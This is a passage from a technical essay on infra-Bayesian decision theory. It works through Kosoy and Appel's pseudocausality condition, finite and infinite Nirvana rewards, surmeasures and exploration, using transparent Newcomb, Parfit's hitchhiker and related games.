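Kosoy and Appel proved that pseudocausality is sufficient for the translation. Given a pseudocausal belief function, one can add Nirvana to obtain a belief function that corresponds to an actual set of environments, and removing Nirvana again returns the original. They use the term "acausal" for hypotheses that need not meet the condition. (The definition also covers unfinished policies, which the translation needs for games without a fixed end.)

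A later definition applies to the game itself, together with the agent's losses. Write ν_π for the distribution over histories that results when the agent follows π and the predictor, with whatever error rate the game gives it, assumes π. A policy is optimal if its expected loss under this distribution is as low as possible. The game is pseudocausal if there is an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

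if supp(ν_π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal

The fairness condition requires at least one optimal policy that the predictor cannot mistake for a worse one without some chance of exposure. Showing that a game fails therefore means checking every optimal policy. Perfect transparent Newcomb has two. The predictor can mistake "one-box only if full" for "always two-box", which has a loss of 0.999, and "always one-box" for "one-box only if empty", which has a loss of 1. Neither mistake has any chance of exposure, so the game fails the condition.

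For a game with a single known predictor, the earlier definition is stricter. Suppose a game meets the earlier definition and π leads only to histories consistent with π*. Then the distribution ν_π must belong to the set for π*. The only ordinary probability distribution in that set is ν_π*, so ν_π equals ν_π* and π is as good as π*. This argument holds whatever the agent's losses are.

The game in which only the empty box counts shows that the converse doesn't hold. "Always one-box" leads to a full box and $1,000,000. This history is also consistent with "one-box only if full", but the belief function gives that policy only an empty box and $1,000. The game therefore breaks the 2020 rule, and the mistake responsible is the hidden one that makes the agent richer. The game still meets the later rule, and the translation gets all its values right.

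The mistake would become harmful if the agent's preferences were reversed, so that it wanted to leave the predictor with as much money as possible. Its best policies would then be "one-box only if full" and "always two-box", each of which costs the predictor only $1,000. But the predictor can mistake the first for "always one-box", and the second for "one-box only if empty", without ever finding out. It then puts in the million, and the agent takes it. With these preferences, the same game with the same predictor fails the later definition too.

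The earlier definition therefore suits someone who wants a set of environments that will work for any utility function. The later one is weaker, but it is enough for someone who wants an agent with known goals to choose well in a particular game.

### What the later definition guarantees

The later definition comes with a theorem about an agent that plays the game over and over. The theorem uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If L_k is the loss in round k, counting from zero, the total loss is

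(1 − γ) × (L_0 + γL_1 + γ²L_2 + …)

When γ is close to 1, distant rounds count almost as much as the present one. Let L* be the lowest expected loss that any policy achieves in a single round of the original game. If the game is pseudocausal, the lowest loss that an agent can guarantee in the translation approaches L* as γ approaches 1. In that case, any family of policies, one for each value of γ, that becomes optimal for the translation in this limit also becomes optimal for the original game.

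To see why, suppose the agent follows π* in every round and Murphy writes in a different policy that nothing contradicts. By the definition, that policy must also be optimal, so the agent's expected loss is still L*. Murphy can raise the loss above L* only by writing in a policy that the agent has some chance of contradicting, and each such choice removes some of the probability.

There are finitely many ways to make a harmful mistake in one round, so for some number α below 1, at most a fraction α of the probability survives each mistake. After m harmful mistakes, at most α^m is left. If α is 0.9, fifty of them leave at most about half of one per cent, and later losses hardly count. Murphy can therefore gain from mispredictions only for a limited time, and in a long enough game those gains have a negligible effect on the average.

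The limit matters for games in which exposure is possible but unlikely, such as transparent Newcomb with a small error rate. The empty-box game and counterfactual mugging don't need it, because the translation already gives the right values in a single round.

Repeating a game that fails the condition does not solve the problem. In such a game, the predictor can mistake any optimal policy for some worse one without risk of exposure, so Murphy can enter that worse policy as the prediction in every round without losing any probability. In perfect transparent Newcomb, the agent's guaranteed loss stays at 0.999 however many rounds it plays, while the best loss in the original game is 0.

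### Fairness to the agent

Philosophers also argue about whether Newcomb's problem is fair, but in a different sense. Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and David Lewis in 1981, defended two-boxing against the taunt that one-boxers end up richer. They answered that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, so the money is not evidence of who chose well.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some games are unfair in this way. A mind reader might hand $1,000,000 to everyone who follows evidential decision theory, or to everyone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. No theory can do well in every game of this sort. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the payout depends on whether the agent predictably one-boxes,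 not on how it comes to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that fairness still needs a precise definition. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, the functional agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, yet Fiona always loses, while Carl, the causal agent, may win by acting differently. The game still seems unfair to Fiona, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't know of a principled way to construct an equivalent game for Carl.

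In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends the causal theorist's side with a game called Bluecomb. An observer looks at each player's eyes and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it judges them to be blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer but wastes $1,000 every month by leaving the other box, while Green could not have done better.

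Wells argues that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue, who does well because of eye colour. Suppose the predictor relies on a brain scan and fills the box for people with some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers then do well because they have that property. Wells concludes that wealth is evidence of good choices only if everyone had the same opportunity to succeed.

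In one game with equal opportunity, in Wells's sense, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. People can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 a month on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Here the difference in wealth comes from their choices.

The comparison with eye colour is weaker than it looks. If Green resolved to one-box from now on, the observer would still see green eyes and leave the box empty, whereas a predictor that tracked such resolutions would start filling the box for a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem who resolved to one-box. Wells can reply that by the time the agent chooses, the scan is over and its result is as fixed as eye colour. That is true, but Wells counts whatever the agent's present act cannot cause as circumstance rather than choice, and a functional theorist rejects that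 division. The argument is a good defence for someone who already accepts causal decision theory, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. The predictor looks only at what the agent would do in front of a full box, so any agent that would leave the $1,000 in that case gets the million, whatever its decision theory or reasons. But the game fails the infra-Bayesian condition, because an agent that would leave the $1,000 can't prove it to a predictor that assumes otherwise.

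Conversely, Bluecomb is unfair to Green, since nothing Green does or would do affects what is in the box, but it trivially meets the infra-Bayesian condition. The box's contents don't depend on the agent's policy, so Bluecomb is already an ordinary environment, with no forecast of the agent's choice that could be wrong.

What the predictor forecasts also matters. Wells describes a variant of Newcomb's problem, Viewcomb, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. If the predictor is 90% reliable, an evidential agent will pay up to $799,000 not to look, because it knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw. The predictor in Viewcomb forecasts only how many boxes the agent will take, not how many it would take if it saw that the opaque box was full.

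Suppose an agent looks in the box before choosing, and would one-box only if the box were full. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing, the agent sees an empty box and takes both. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the agent sees a full box and takes only that one. The agent makes either forecast true, so even a predictor that is never wrong can leave the box empty, and the agent's policy doesn't determine what it gets. In transparent Newcomb, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if the box were full, so if this agent finds an empty box and takes both, the predictor has made a mistake.

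## How likely the exposure of a wrong prediction must be

Transparent Newcomb fails the fairness condition only when the predictor is perfect. A predictor that sometimes acts on the wrong forecast will occasionally fill the box for an agent it has misjudged, and that agent can then prove it wrong by leaving the smaller prize. How often this must happen for the condition to hold depends on how much Nirvana is worth.

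### A slip that exposes a misprediction

Appel's version of the game uses smaller prizes. One transparent box holds $1. The predictor normally puts $100 in the other if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. With probability ε the predictor does the opposite, filling the box for an agent it expects to two-box and leaving it empty for one it expects to one-box. The agent knows ε.

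Suppose an agent would one-box only if the box were full, and the environment has "always two-box" written in. The predictor tries to leave the box empty and succeeds with probability 1 − ε. In that case the agent takes both boxes, as the written-in policy prescribes, and gets $1. With probability ε, the predictor fills the box by mistake. The agent then takes only that box, which contradicts the written-in policy, and goes to Nirvana.

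This case involves both a misprediction and a slip, which occurs at the error rate ε. The agent can expose the misprediction only if the slip occurs.

Let N be the value of Nirvana in dollars. For this agent, the two environments that matter are worth

"always two-box" written in: (1 − ε) + εN

the agent's own policy written in: 100(1 − ε) + ε

The last ε is the $1 that the agent collects when the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. The agent's policy prescribes taking both boxes in that case, so the agent does not go to Nirvana.

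Murphy picks the environment that is worth less. If N is infinite, the mismatched environment is worth more than the accurate one for every ε above zero, so the policy keeps its true value. This holds whether the error rate is one in ten or one in a trillion. Kosoy and Appel therefore count the noisy game as pseudocausal, though the same game with a perfect predictor is not.

### How much a finite Nirvana must be worth

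A finite Nirvana has to make up for what the misprediction costs. The mismatched environment is worth at least as much as the accurate one when

(1 − ε) + εN ≥ 100(1 − ε) + ε, that is, when N ≥ 99/ε − 98

At ε = 0.01, N must be at least $9,802, which is about 97 times the largest prize in the game. The figure rises to $98,902 at ε = 0.001 and to about $99 million at one in a million. (Appel supplies the prizes and the Nirvana rule. The sums here and in the table below are not Appel's but follow from them.)

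The table gives the worst case for each policy at ε = 0.01, over all four written-in policies.

| Policy | True value | N = $101 | N = $1,000 | N = $9,802 | N infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $99.00 | $1.01 | $10.00 | $98.02 | $99.00 |
| One-box only if full | $99.01 | $2.00 | $10.99 | $99.01 | $99.01 |
| One-box only if empty | $1.01 | $1.01 | $1.01 | $1.01 | $1.01 |
| Always two-box | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

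The $101 column matters most because $101 is the most anyone can win in this game, and a finite Nirvana is normally worth the same as the best ordinary outcome. At that value, "one-box only if full" ties with "always two-box", although its true value is almost fifty times as high.

The tie is exact, and it doesn't depend on ε being 0.01. A correctly predicted two-boxer gets $1 when the box is empty and $101 when the predictor fills it by mistake. An agent mistaken for a two-boxer also gets $1 when the box is empty, and when the predictor fills it by mistake, the agent gets Nirvana, which is worth $101 too, so the two do equally well. At N = $101, "one-box only if full" recovers its true value only if ε is at least 99/199, or about 0.497, and at that error rate always two-boxing is equally good in the original game.

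Any N above $101 breaks the tie in favor of one-boxing on a full box, by a margin of ε × (N − 101), which is one cent at N = $102. So an agent with only this hypothesis needs very little extra Nirvana to choose correctly. It needs the $9,802 to get the values right as well.

### Why the right choice can still be fragile

An agent that holds several hypotheses also needs the values to be right, because it weighs the hypotheses against one another. Appel shows the danger of wrong values with a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which the driver is right 99% of the time. Dying in the desert has a utility of 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5.

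| Written-in policy | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pay (99% chance of a lift) | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.99 × N |
| Refuse (1% chance of a lift) | 0.01 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| **Worst case if N = 100** | **0.396** | **0.005** |
| **Worst case if N = 1** | **0.01** | **0.005** |

With Nirvana worth 100, the agent values each policy correctly. With Nirvana worth 1, it still pays, but Appel finds the values of the two policies suspiciously close and adds that small changes to the problem can produce a wrong decision.

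One such change is for the agent to assign a probability of 0.05 to the hypothesis that the driver rescues everyone, in which case paying is worth 0.4 and refusing 0.5. With N = 1, paying is now worth 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0295 and refusing is worth 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.02975, so the agent refuses. With the correct values, paying would be worth about 0.396 and refusing about 0.030, and the agent would have to be nearly 80% sure that the driver rescues everyone before refusing made sense.

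The translation shrinks the importance of the accurate driver by a factor of about eighty. It doesn't change the agent's preferred choice under the hypothesis that the driver is accurate, so someone who tested that hypothesis alone would not notice anything wrong.

### Exposure weighed against harm

The examples suggest that a mistake with large effects needs a large chance of exposure. In later work Appel turned this into an exact condition. Let Nirvana be worth 1, and let every ordinary outcome be worth between 0 and x, where x is at most 1. Take any written-in policy and any real policy, and write q for the probability that the agent contradicts the written-in policy. Write D for the size of the change that the misprediction makes to what happens. The condition is

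q ≥ x × D

If it holds for every pair of policies, the translation leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

The measure D is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It compares what would happen if the agent really followed the written-in policy with what would happen if the predictor read the real policy correctly. (If the belief function gives the real policy a set of several distributions, D is the distance to the nearest of them.)

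In the $100 game, the critical case is again the agent that one-boxes only if the box is full, with "always two-box" written in. Here q is ε and D is 1 − ε. At ε = 0.01 the condition becomes x ≤ 0.01/0.99 = 1/99, so Nirvana must be worth at least 99 times the largest prize, or $9,999. This is slightly more than the $9,802 required for an agent that values the outcomes in dollars, because the condition covers every way of valuing them within the range.

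If Nirvana is worth no more than the best ordinary outcome, x is 1. The chance of exposure must then be at least as large as the whole change the mistake causes. In the transparent game, ε would have to be at least one half.

Appel illustrates the trade-off with an agent that dies and faces judgment by the Egyptian god Anubis. If Anubis favors the agent, it goes on to a good afterlife. Otherwise, a monster devours it. Anubis decides by predicting what the agent would do in a situation that has only a tiny chance of arising in the afterlife. The agent would lose almost everything if Anubis misjudged it, and the chance of proving him wrong is far too small to make up for that.

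One way to make this problem safe for the translation is to weaken the effect of the forecast. If the situation comes up once in a thousand afterlives and Nirvana is worth the same as the best of them, the forecast must shift the agent's chance of a good afterlife by no more than one in a thousand. The other way is to shrink the agent's ordinary utilities until they all lie between 0 and 0.001. Nirvana is then so much better than anything else that a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching it makes up for the loss.

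A particular game may not need the full condition. When a perfect blackmailer in XOR blackmail mistakes a payer for a refuser, the payer exposes the mistake only 1% of the time, although the mistake changes everything that happens. This breaks the condition for x = 1. But the mistake usually saves the payer $1,000, so Murphy has no reason to choose it, and the finite translation still handles the game correctly. The full condition matters to someone who wants a guarantee before knowing what the agent will value.

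### Exposure that comes too late

Kosoy and Appel give two limits on a finite Nirvana. The situation that exposes the mistake must not be too improbable or too far in the future.

The limit on time depends on how Nirvana's utility is defined. If every history that reaches Nirvana has a total utility of 1, the agent loses nothing by waiting a long time to get there. If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 in each round from the moment it enters Nirvana, it never recovers what it lost while waiting.

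Even a short delay before exposure can matter. For example, an agent might earn 0.9 a round when the predictor is right and nothing while it is wrong, but be certain to expose a wrong prediction after t rounds. With a discount factor γ, an accurate prediction is worth 0.9 overall and a wrong one is worth γ^t, so Murphy prefers to predict accurately only if γ^t is at least 0.9. Exposure must therefore come within 10 rounds at γ = 0.99 and within 105 at γ = 0.999. If Nirvana were infinite, any delay would be acceptable as long as exposure remained possible.

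A more patient agent can tolerate a longer wait, so enough patience solves the problem when the delay is fixed. But Appel points out that mispredictions might concern situations further and further in the future, so that the delay grows faster than the agent's patience. At the time of that work, Appel still regarded the reward-by-reward version as unproved.

### Playing the noisy game repeatedly

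The tie at $101 comes from a single round, in which a misjudged agent has one chance to expose the predictor. Playing many rounds gives the agent more chances, which partly makes up for Nirvana being finite.

The later infra-Bayesian version of the theory, which treats acting against the written-in policy as a contradiction, works this out for a slightly different game. The prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000 again, and the predictor errs in only one direction. It always fills the box for an agent that would one-box on seeing it full. For an agent that would take both, it fills the box with probability ε, where ε is below 0.999. The loss is 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, and 1 for nothing. For $1,000 it is

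β = 1 − 1,000/1,001,000 ≈ 0.999

In a single round, Murphy chooses "always two-box" as the prediction against either of the main policies. An agent that always two-boxes finds the box empty with probability 1 − ε and loses β. Otherwise it gets the largest prize and loses 0. An agent that would one-box only if the box were full also loses β when the box is empty. When the box is full, it contradicts the prediction, and the missing probability adds nothing to its loss. Both policies therefore have an expected loss of β(1 − ε), so they tie, as in the $100 game.

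Suppose the agent plays two rounds and we average its loss. If Murphy sets the prediction to "always two-box" both times, the agent that one-boxes on a full box avoids contradicting it only if both boxes are empty. This has probability (1 − ε)², so its expected average loss is β(1 − ε)². The two-boxer never contradicts the prediction, and its expected average loss is still β(1 − ε), so two rounds are enough to break the tie.

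Over n rounds of constant misprediction, the losses are

one-box only if full: β(1 − ε)^n

always two-box: β(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the first is about 0.00003 and the second about 0.90.

Murphy can do better than mispredict constantly, though, because each misprediction risks losing everything gained so far. If Murphy mispredicts in only m of the n rounds and predicts accurately in the rest, the expected average loss for the agent that one-boxes on a full box is

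(1 − ε)^m × [ m × β + (n − m) × 0.001 ] / n

Each further misprediction increases the number of bad rounds by a fraction of about 1/m but reduces the surviving probability by a fraction ε, so Murphy should stop when m reaches roughly 1/ε. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, Murphy's best choice is nine mispredictions, which leaves a probability of 0.387 and gives an average loss of about 0.035. This is more than a thousand times the loss from constant misprediction but still far below the two-boxer's 0.90.

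For any small error rate ε, the surviving probability at m = 1/ε is about 0.37. The agent's worst-case loss is then roughly 0.37/(εn), so the number of rounds needed to reduce it to a given level grows as 1/ε. The table gives the worst-case average loss for "one-box only if full", with Murphy choosing the m that maximizes the loss in each case.

| ε | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | Always two-box, any number |
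|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.348 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.903 | 0.366 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.904 | 0.367 | 0.037 | 0.998 |

Each tenfold fall in the error rate shifts the figures about one column to the right. The more accurate the predictor, the longer the agent has to play before the translation describes its prospects well. The loss eventually settles at about 0.001, which is the loss for winning $1,000,000 and the lowest that any policy can achieve in the original game.

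Discounting leads to much the same result. With γ = 0.99, the agent has an effective horizon of about 100 rounds. Murphy does best to mispredict in the earliest rounds, where losses count most, and at ε = 0.1 the agent's worst-case loss is about 0.034. The result depends on whether the agent's horizon is long compared with 1/ε.

These losses occur only in the agent's hypothesis, where an imagined adversary chooses the predictions. Against a real predictor of this kind, an agent that one-boxes when the box is full wins $1,000,000 in every round from the start. Repetition gives the agent a reason to prefer this policy but doesn't change what the policy earns.

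The calculation also depends on missing probability erasing losses the agent has already incurred. If the agent contradicts the prediction in round 50, the entire history drops out of the calculation, including the losses from the first 49 rounds. If the agent instead kept its earlier losses and had none after the contradiction, its worst-case loss would be about 0.09 at ε = 0.1 and n = 100. That is more than twice 0.035, but it also falls roughly in proportion to 1/(εn), so under either rule the tie breaks after a number of rounds on the order of 1/ε.

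### Finite or infinite Nirvana

An infinite Nirvana handles any positive chance of exposure in a single round, but infra-Bayesian writers moved away from it. Kosoy and Appel chose it in 2020 to reproduce the choices of updateless decision theory in as many problems as possible. Even then, they thought a finite Nirvana would be more elegant.

If an observation rules out a branch that contains an infinite Nirvana, the constant b becomes infinite, so Kosoy and Appel had to remove such cases before every update. To combine several hypotheses into a prior, they had to remove Nirvana, mix the hypotheses and then put Nirvana back. Appel later concluded that these difficulties arose because the theory combined an infinite reward with utilities between 0 and 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, a contradiction is naturally worth 1, and the special rules are no longer necessary.

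A finite Nirvana reward also suits the study of learning, where researchers usually assume bounded, discounted rewards and try to prove limits on an agent's regret. An infinite reward doesn't fit this approach, since a policy with even a small chance of missing it would have infinite regret.

The two versions also treat hypotheses that predict the agent's own behavior differently. In one of Appel's examples, a set contains two distributions. Under the first, the agent is certain to follow a policy π and gets a utility of 0.8. Under the second, it has only a 0.3 chance of following π and gets just 0.1 if it does. With a finite Nirvana, the expected utility of π under the second distribution is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73, so Murphy picks that distribution and the value of π drops modestly, from 0.8 to 0.73. With an infinite Nirvana, the expected utility of π under the second distribution is infinite,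 so Murphy picks the first and the agent expects 0.8.

The difference becomes serious when the agent mixes hypotheses. An agent might give a weight of 0.1 to a hypothesis that it will certainly never press a button, and a weight of 0.9 to one on which it can press the button and would get a utility of 0. Not pressing yields 0.5 on both. If Nirvana is worth 1, pressing the button is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so the agent doesn't press it. If Nirvana is worth infinitely much, so is pressing, even if the first hypothesis has a weight of only one in a million.

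A defender of infinite Nirvana can reply that the careless hypothesis breaks Kosoy and Appel's rule that Murphy must always be able to keep the agent out of Nirvana. If every hypothesis obeys the rule, the agent never acts for the sake of the infinite reward. This seems a good answer for a few hypotheses that someone has checked individually. It is less reassuring for an agent that has to consider many hypotheses, because a single faulty one can override all the others if Nirvana is infinite, whereas its influence is limited by its weight if Nirvana is finite.

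The strongest argument for infinite Nirvana is that many Newcomb-like problems happen only once. The dying hitchhiker, for example, has no later rounds in which to correct a distorted estimate. Even when the game repeats, the finite version would need millions of rounds to become accurate if the predictor errs only once in a million. For one-off problems with a known error rate, an agent could also use the belief function directly, without Nirvana, if there are few enough policies to work through. The finite version makes the most sense for an agent that learns from long experience and faces a predictor that errs fairly often.

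A large finite Nirvana is a possible compromise. Appel describes its size as a dial. A larger value lets the translation capture more decision problems, but it also makes the agent keener to do whatever its hypotheses predict it won't. To choose the value, a designer needs a lower bound on the error rate ε, because the value required in the transparent game grows as 1/ε. If the error rate is unknown and might be arbitrarily small, no finite value is large enough.

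## Predictors that can never be shown wrong

Some predictors give an agent they have misjudged no chance to prove them wrong. Examples are the perfect predictor in transparent Newcomb and the perfect driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. No set of ordinary environments reproduces these games, however much Nirvana is worth. Kosoy and Appel still offer several ways to represent them, though Kosoy has also suggested that an agent may not need to succeed in them.

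### Keeping the belief function

The simplest option is to keep the belief function as an acausal hypothesis and not use environments. Most of what Kosoy and Appel prove about other hypotheses also holds for acausal ones. The agent can mix several acausal hypotheses into a prior and update them on what it observes.

Updating works even when the agent considers an act that seems to contradict what it has just seen. Suppose the perfect driver has brought the agent to the city, and the agent is deciding whether to pay. For a policy of paying, the belief function gave the city a probability of 1, so the weight is 1, the constant is zero, and paying is worth −$1,000. For a policy of refusing, the belief function gave the city a probability of 0, so the weight is 0 and the constant is the value of the desert branch, −$1,000,000. The agent pays because refusing is therefore worth −$1,000,000.

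This agrees with the plan the agent would have made in the desert, and Kosoy and Appel prove that it always will. But the calculation is strange in the city, because the agent values refusing to pay as if it meant being left in the desert, although it can see that it has been rescued. A causal decision theorist will say that the agent should act on what it sees. The agent's best reply is that only agents who make this calculation get a lift.

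This approach requires the agent to compare whole policies, which is easy in the hitchhiker problem but not in a long game. Kosoy and Appel treat the use of Nirvana partly as a matter of taste, since a reader who finds it ugly can work with belief functions alone.

### An error rate that may be arbitrarily small

The difficulty with perfect predictors can also arise with predictors that make some mistakes, as real ones presumably do. Suppose an agent knows only that the predictor's error rate is above 0 and at most 0.01. This range has no smallest member, which is enough to cause the difficulty.

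The table shows transparent Newcomb with prizes of $100 and $1 and an infinite reward for Nirvana. The agent would one-box only if the box were full.

| Error rate ε | Value if mistaken for an "always two-box" agent | Value if predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | infinite | $99.01 |
| 0.001 | infinite | $99.90 |
| 0.0001 | infinite | $99.99 |
| Limit as ε approaches 0 | $1 | $100 |

At every error rate in the range, the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, which gives the agent a chance of Nirvana. In the limit it never makes this mistake, and the value drops from infinity to $1.

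Kosoy and Appel require their sets to contain their limits, and the result depends on when the agent adds them. Suppose it adds them to the set of environments. The environments with "always two-box" written in approach a limit in which the box is certain to be empty. There the agent takes both boxes, gets $1 and has no chance of Nirvana, so Murphy picks this environment. The worst case for "one-box only if full" falls from $99.01 to $1, even though the agent could have proved wrong every predictor it considered possible before adding the limits.

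Now suppose that, for each policy, the agent first discards the environments that offer that policy any chance of Nirvana, and only then adds the limits. For "one-box only if full", this removes all the mispredictions. In the remaining environments, the predictor is correct and fills the box with a probability of at least 0.99. In their limit, the box is certain to be full, so the worst case stays at $99.01. Always two-boxing is worth $1 at worst, so the agent correctly chooses "one-box only if full".

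The resulting belief function still isn't pseudocausal. The set for "always two-box" now includes a limit where the box is certainly empty, which violates the condition just as it does in the perfect game. So again, no set of ordinary environments is equivalent to the belief function.

A known lower limit on ε would solve the problem. If the predictor's error rate is at least one in a million, the bad limit never arises, and an infinite Nirvana handles the game. Some belief in a lower limit may be enough for the right choice. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.1 to an error rate of exactly 0.01, and 0.9 to the full range, including the bad limit. "One-box only if full" is then worth 0.1 × $99.01 + 0.9 × $1 = $10.80, and always two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.10. The first figure is far too low, but the agent still prefers the right policy.

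When Nirvana is finite, repeating the problem does not replace a lower limit on the error rate, because for any fixed number of rounds Murphy can choose a rate so small that the predictor is very unlikely to be shown wrong.

### Outcomes with infinitesimal probability

The difference between the two orders suggested to Kosoy and Appel that Murphy should not be able to reach a case without Nirvana by taking the limit of cases that all contain some chance of it. They enforce this rule with an object called a surmeasure.

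A surmeasure is a measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana. A history with positive probability must be labelled "possible". A history with zero probability may also be labelled "possible", and Kosoy and Appel then write its probability as 0+. This infinitesimal probability adds nothing to the total but makes the expected reward infinite. A survironment is an environment that allows histories with probability 0+.

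In perfect transparent Newcomb, the survironment with "always two-box" hard-coded has an empty box with probability 1 and a full box with probability 0+. An agent that would one-box on a full box therefore has an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana, so Murphy does not choose this survironment. Murphy avoids every other misprediction for the same reason, because a full box and an empty one are now both possible whatever the predictor assumes. Each policy therefore gets its value from the original game. The two policies that one-box on a full box are worth $100, "always two-box" is worth $1, and "one-box only if empty" is worth nothing.

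For limits to respect the labels, Kosoy and Appel also need a new way of measuring how close two measures are. On the usual definition, a one-in-a-billion chance of Nirvana is very close to no chance. Their surmetric is

distance = max(ordinary distance, γ^t)

where γ is a number below 1, and t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that one measure labels possible and the other impossible. (The ordinary distance includes any difference between the constants b.) If γ is 0.9 and the measures disagree about a history two steps long, they are at least 0.81 apart, however improbable that history is. The mispredicting environments can't approach one without Nirvana, because the distance never falls below this figure. They approach the survironment with a 0+ chance instead.

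Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 1 shows that this construction is less arbitrary than it looks. One could instead start with the requirement that measures giving a particular Nirvana history positive probability never converge to an ordinary measure giving it zero probability. According to the theorem, the surmetric yields exactly this notion of convergence, and adding the limits that ordinary measures lack under the surmetric produces the surmeasures, much as filling the gaps between fractions produces the real numbers. Anyone who holds that a small chance of Nirvana is never close to no chance must therefore accept something like 0+.

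Theorem 3.2 connects surmeasures to belief functions. It starts with an acausal hypothesis defined on unfinished policies, which specify the agent's acts for a limited number of rounds. The construction builds the new set for a policy from the old sets for all its shorter versions. Where a history ends because the shorter version specifies no further acts, Nirvana follows the agent's next act. The construction also gives a 0+ chance to Nirvana histories that would otherwise have no chance.

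The theorem states that adding Nirvana to an acausal hypothesis produces a surcausal one, which corresponds to a set of survironments. Removing Nirvana then returns the original hypothesis exactly, and removing it from any other surcausal hypothesis also leaves an acausal one. Since Kosoy and Appel can recover complete policies from unfinished ones, an agent can describe any acausal hypothesis as uncertainty about which survironment it is in.

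This translation is elegant but adds no evidence about the predictor. Two survironments can agree on every probability and differ only in whether a full box is impossible or has a 0+ chance. An agent that would one-box on a full box gets $1 if a full box is impossible, but has infinite expected reward if it has a 0+ chance. The agent could not learn from any record of play which survironment it was in, since an event with zero probability never shows up in the record. The labels "impossible" and "0+" come from the belief function, which already paired one-boxers with a full box.

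Surmeasures also need an infinite Nirvana, because a 0+ chance of any finite reward is worth nothing. Kosoy has described a related idea for the later version of the theory, in which contradictory branches disappear and the agent minimises its loss. If one adds a constant c to every loss, the expected loss no longer includes the share of c from branches that disappear, so a 1% chance of contradiction lowers it by an extra 0.01 × c. As c grows without limit, Murphy has to avoid any positive chance of contradiction. A chance of exactly zero still does not lower the loss, so this does not repair the perfect game. Kosoy thinks the limiting rule is incompatible with learning, because its verdicts can change abruptly when a probability changes by an arbitrarily small amount.

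### Letting the agent explore

Kosoy and Appel's other remedy keeps ordinary probabilities but makes the agent sometimes depart from its intended policy. In each round a coin flip selects either "normal" or "explore", and on "explore" the agent does the opposite of what it intended. The agent always knows what it intended to do.

Omega knows how the coin landed. It starts from the policy it thinks the agent intends, reverses the act if the coin landed on "explore", and fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box when it sees a full box. The agent goes to Nirvana if its intention on seeing the box differs from the one Omega assumed.

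Suppose the agent intends to one-box only if the box is full, and Omega wrongly assumes that it always intends to two-box. If the coin lands on "normal", Omega leaves the box empty and the agent takes both boxes, so nothing reveals the mistake. If the coin lands on "explore", Omega expects the agent to do the reverse of two-boxing, so it fills the box. The agent sees a full box and intends to take only that one. The coin makes it reach for both, but its intention has already contradicted Omega's assumption, so it goes to Nirvana.

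Whatever policy Omega assumes, the box is full for one outcome of the coin flip and empty for the other. The agent therefore has some chance of facing each situation, and of exposing any mistake Omega has made about what it intends to do there. The table gives the results when Omega predicts correctly and the coin lands on "explore" 1% of the time.

| Intended policy | Coin says "normal" | Coin says "explore" | Expected payoff |
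|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | full box, $100 | empty box, takes both, $1 | $99.01 |
| One-box only if full | full box, $100 | empty box, takes only that, $0 | $99.00 |
| One-box only if empty | empty box, $0 | full box, takes only that, $100 | $1.00 |
| Always two-box | empty box, $1 | full box, takes only that, $100 | $1.99 |

This isn't quite the original problem, in which the two best policies tie at $100. Here, "always one-box" earns a cent more than "one-box only if full", whereas with a predictor that errs 1% of the time it earns a cent less. Under either policy, the agent meets an empty box only when the coin is about to reverse its intended act, so it can take the $1 only by intending to leave it. These differences shrink to nothing as exploration becomes rarer, but they suggest that the agent is now choosing something slightly different.

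The change to Omega's behaviour is larger. If Omega ignored the coin, exploration would be useless. An Omega that assumed "always two-box" would leave the box empty every time, so the coin could only change what the agent did with an empty box. The chance of exposure depends on the predictor sometimes filling the box for a supposed two-boxer, which the agent can't bring about by being erratic.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver would have to rescue a supposed cheat whenever she foresaw that the coin would make it pay, and leave an honest agent in the desert whenever she foresaw that the coin would make it refuse. The hitchhiker could reasonably object that this is a different offer from the original one.

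Exploration is a sensible assumption for a learning agent that tries acts at random. Even then, Nirvana must be either infinite or finite but large. With 1% exploration, it must be worth at least $9,801 for "one-box only if full" to keep its full value in this game. For an agent that never acts against its intentions, assuming exploration solves a similar problem but not the original one.

### Whether an agent should be expected to succeed

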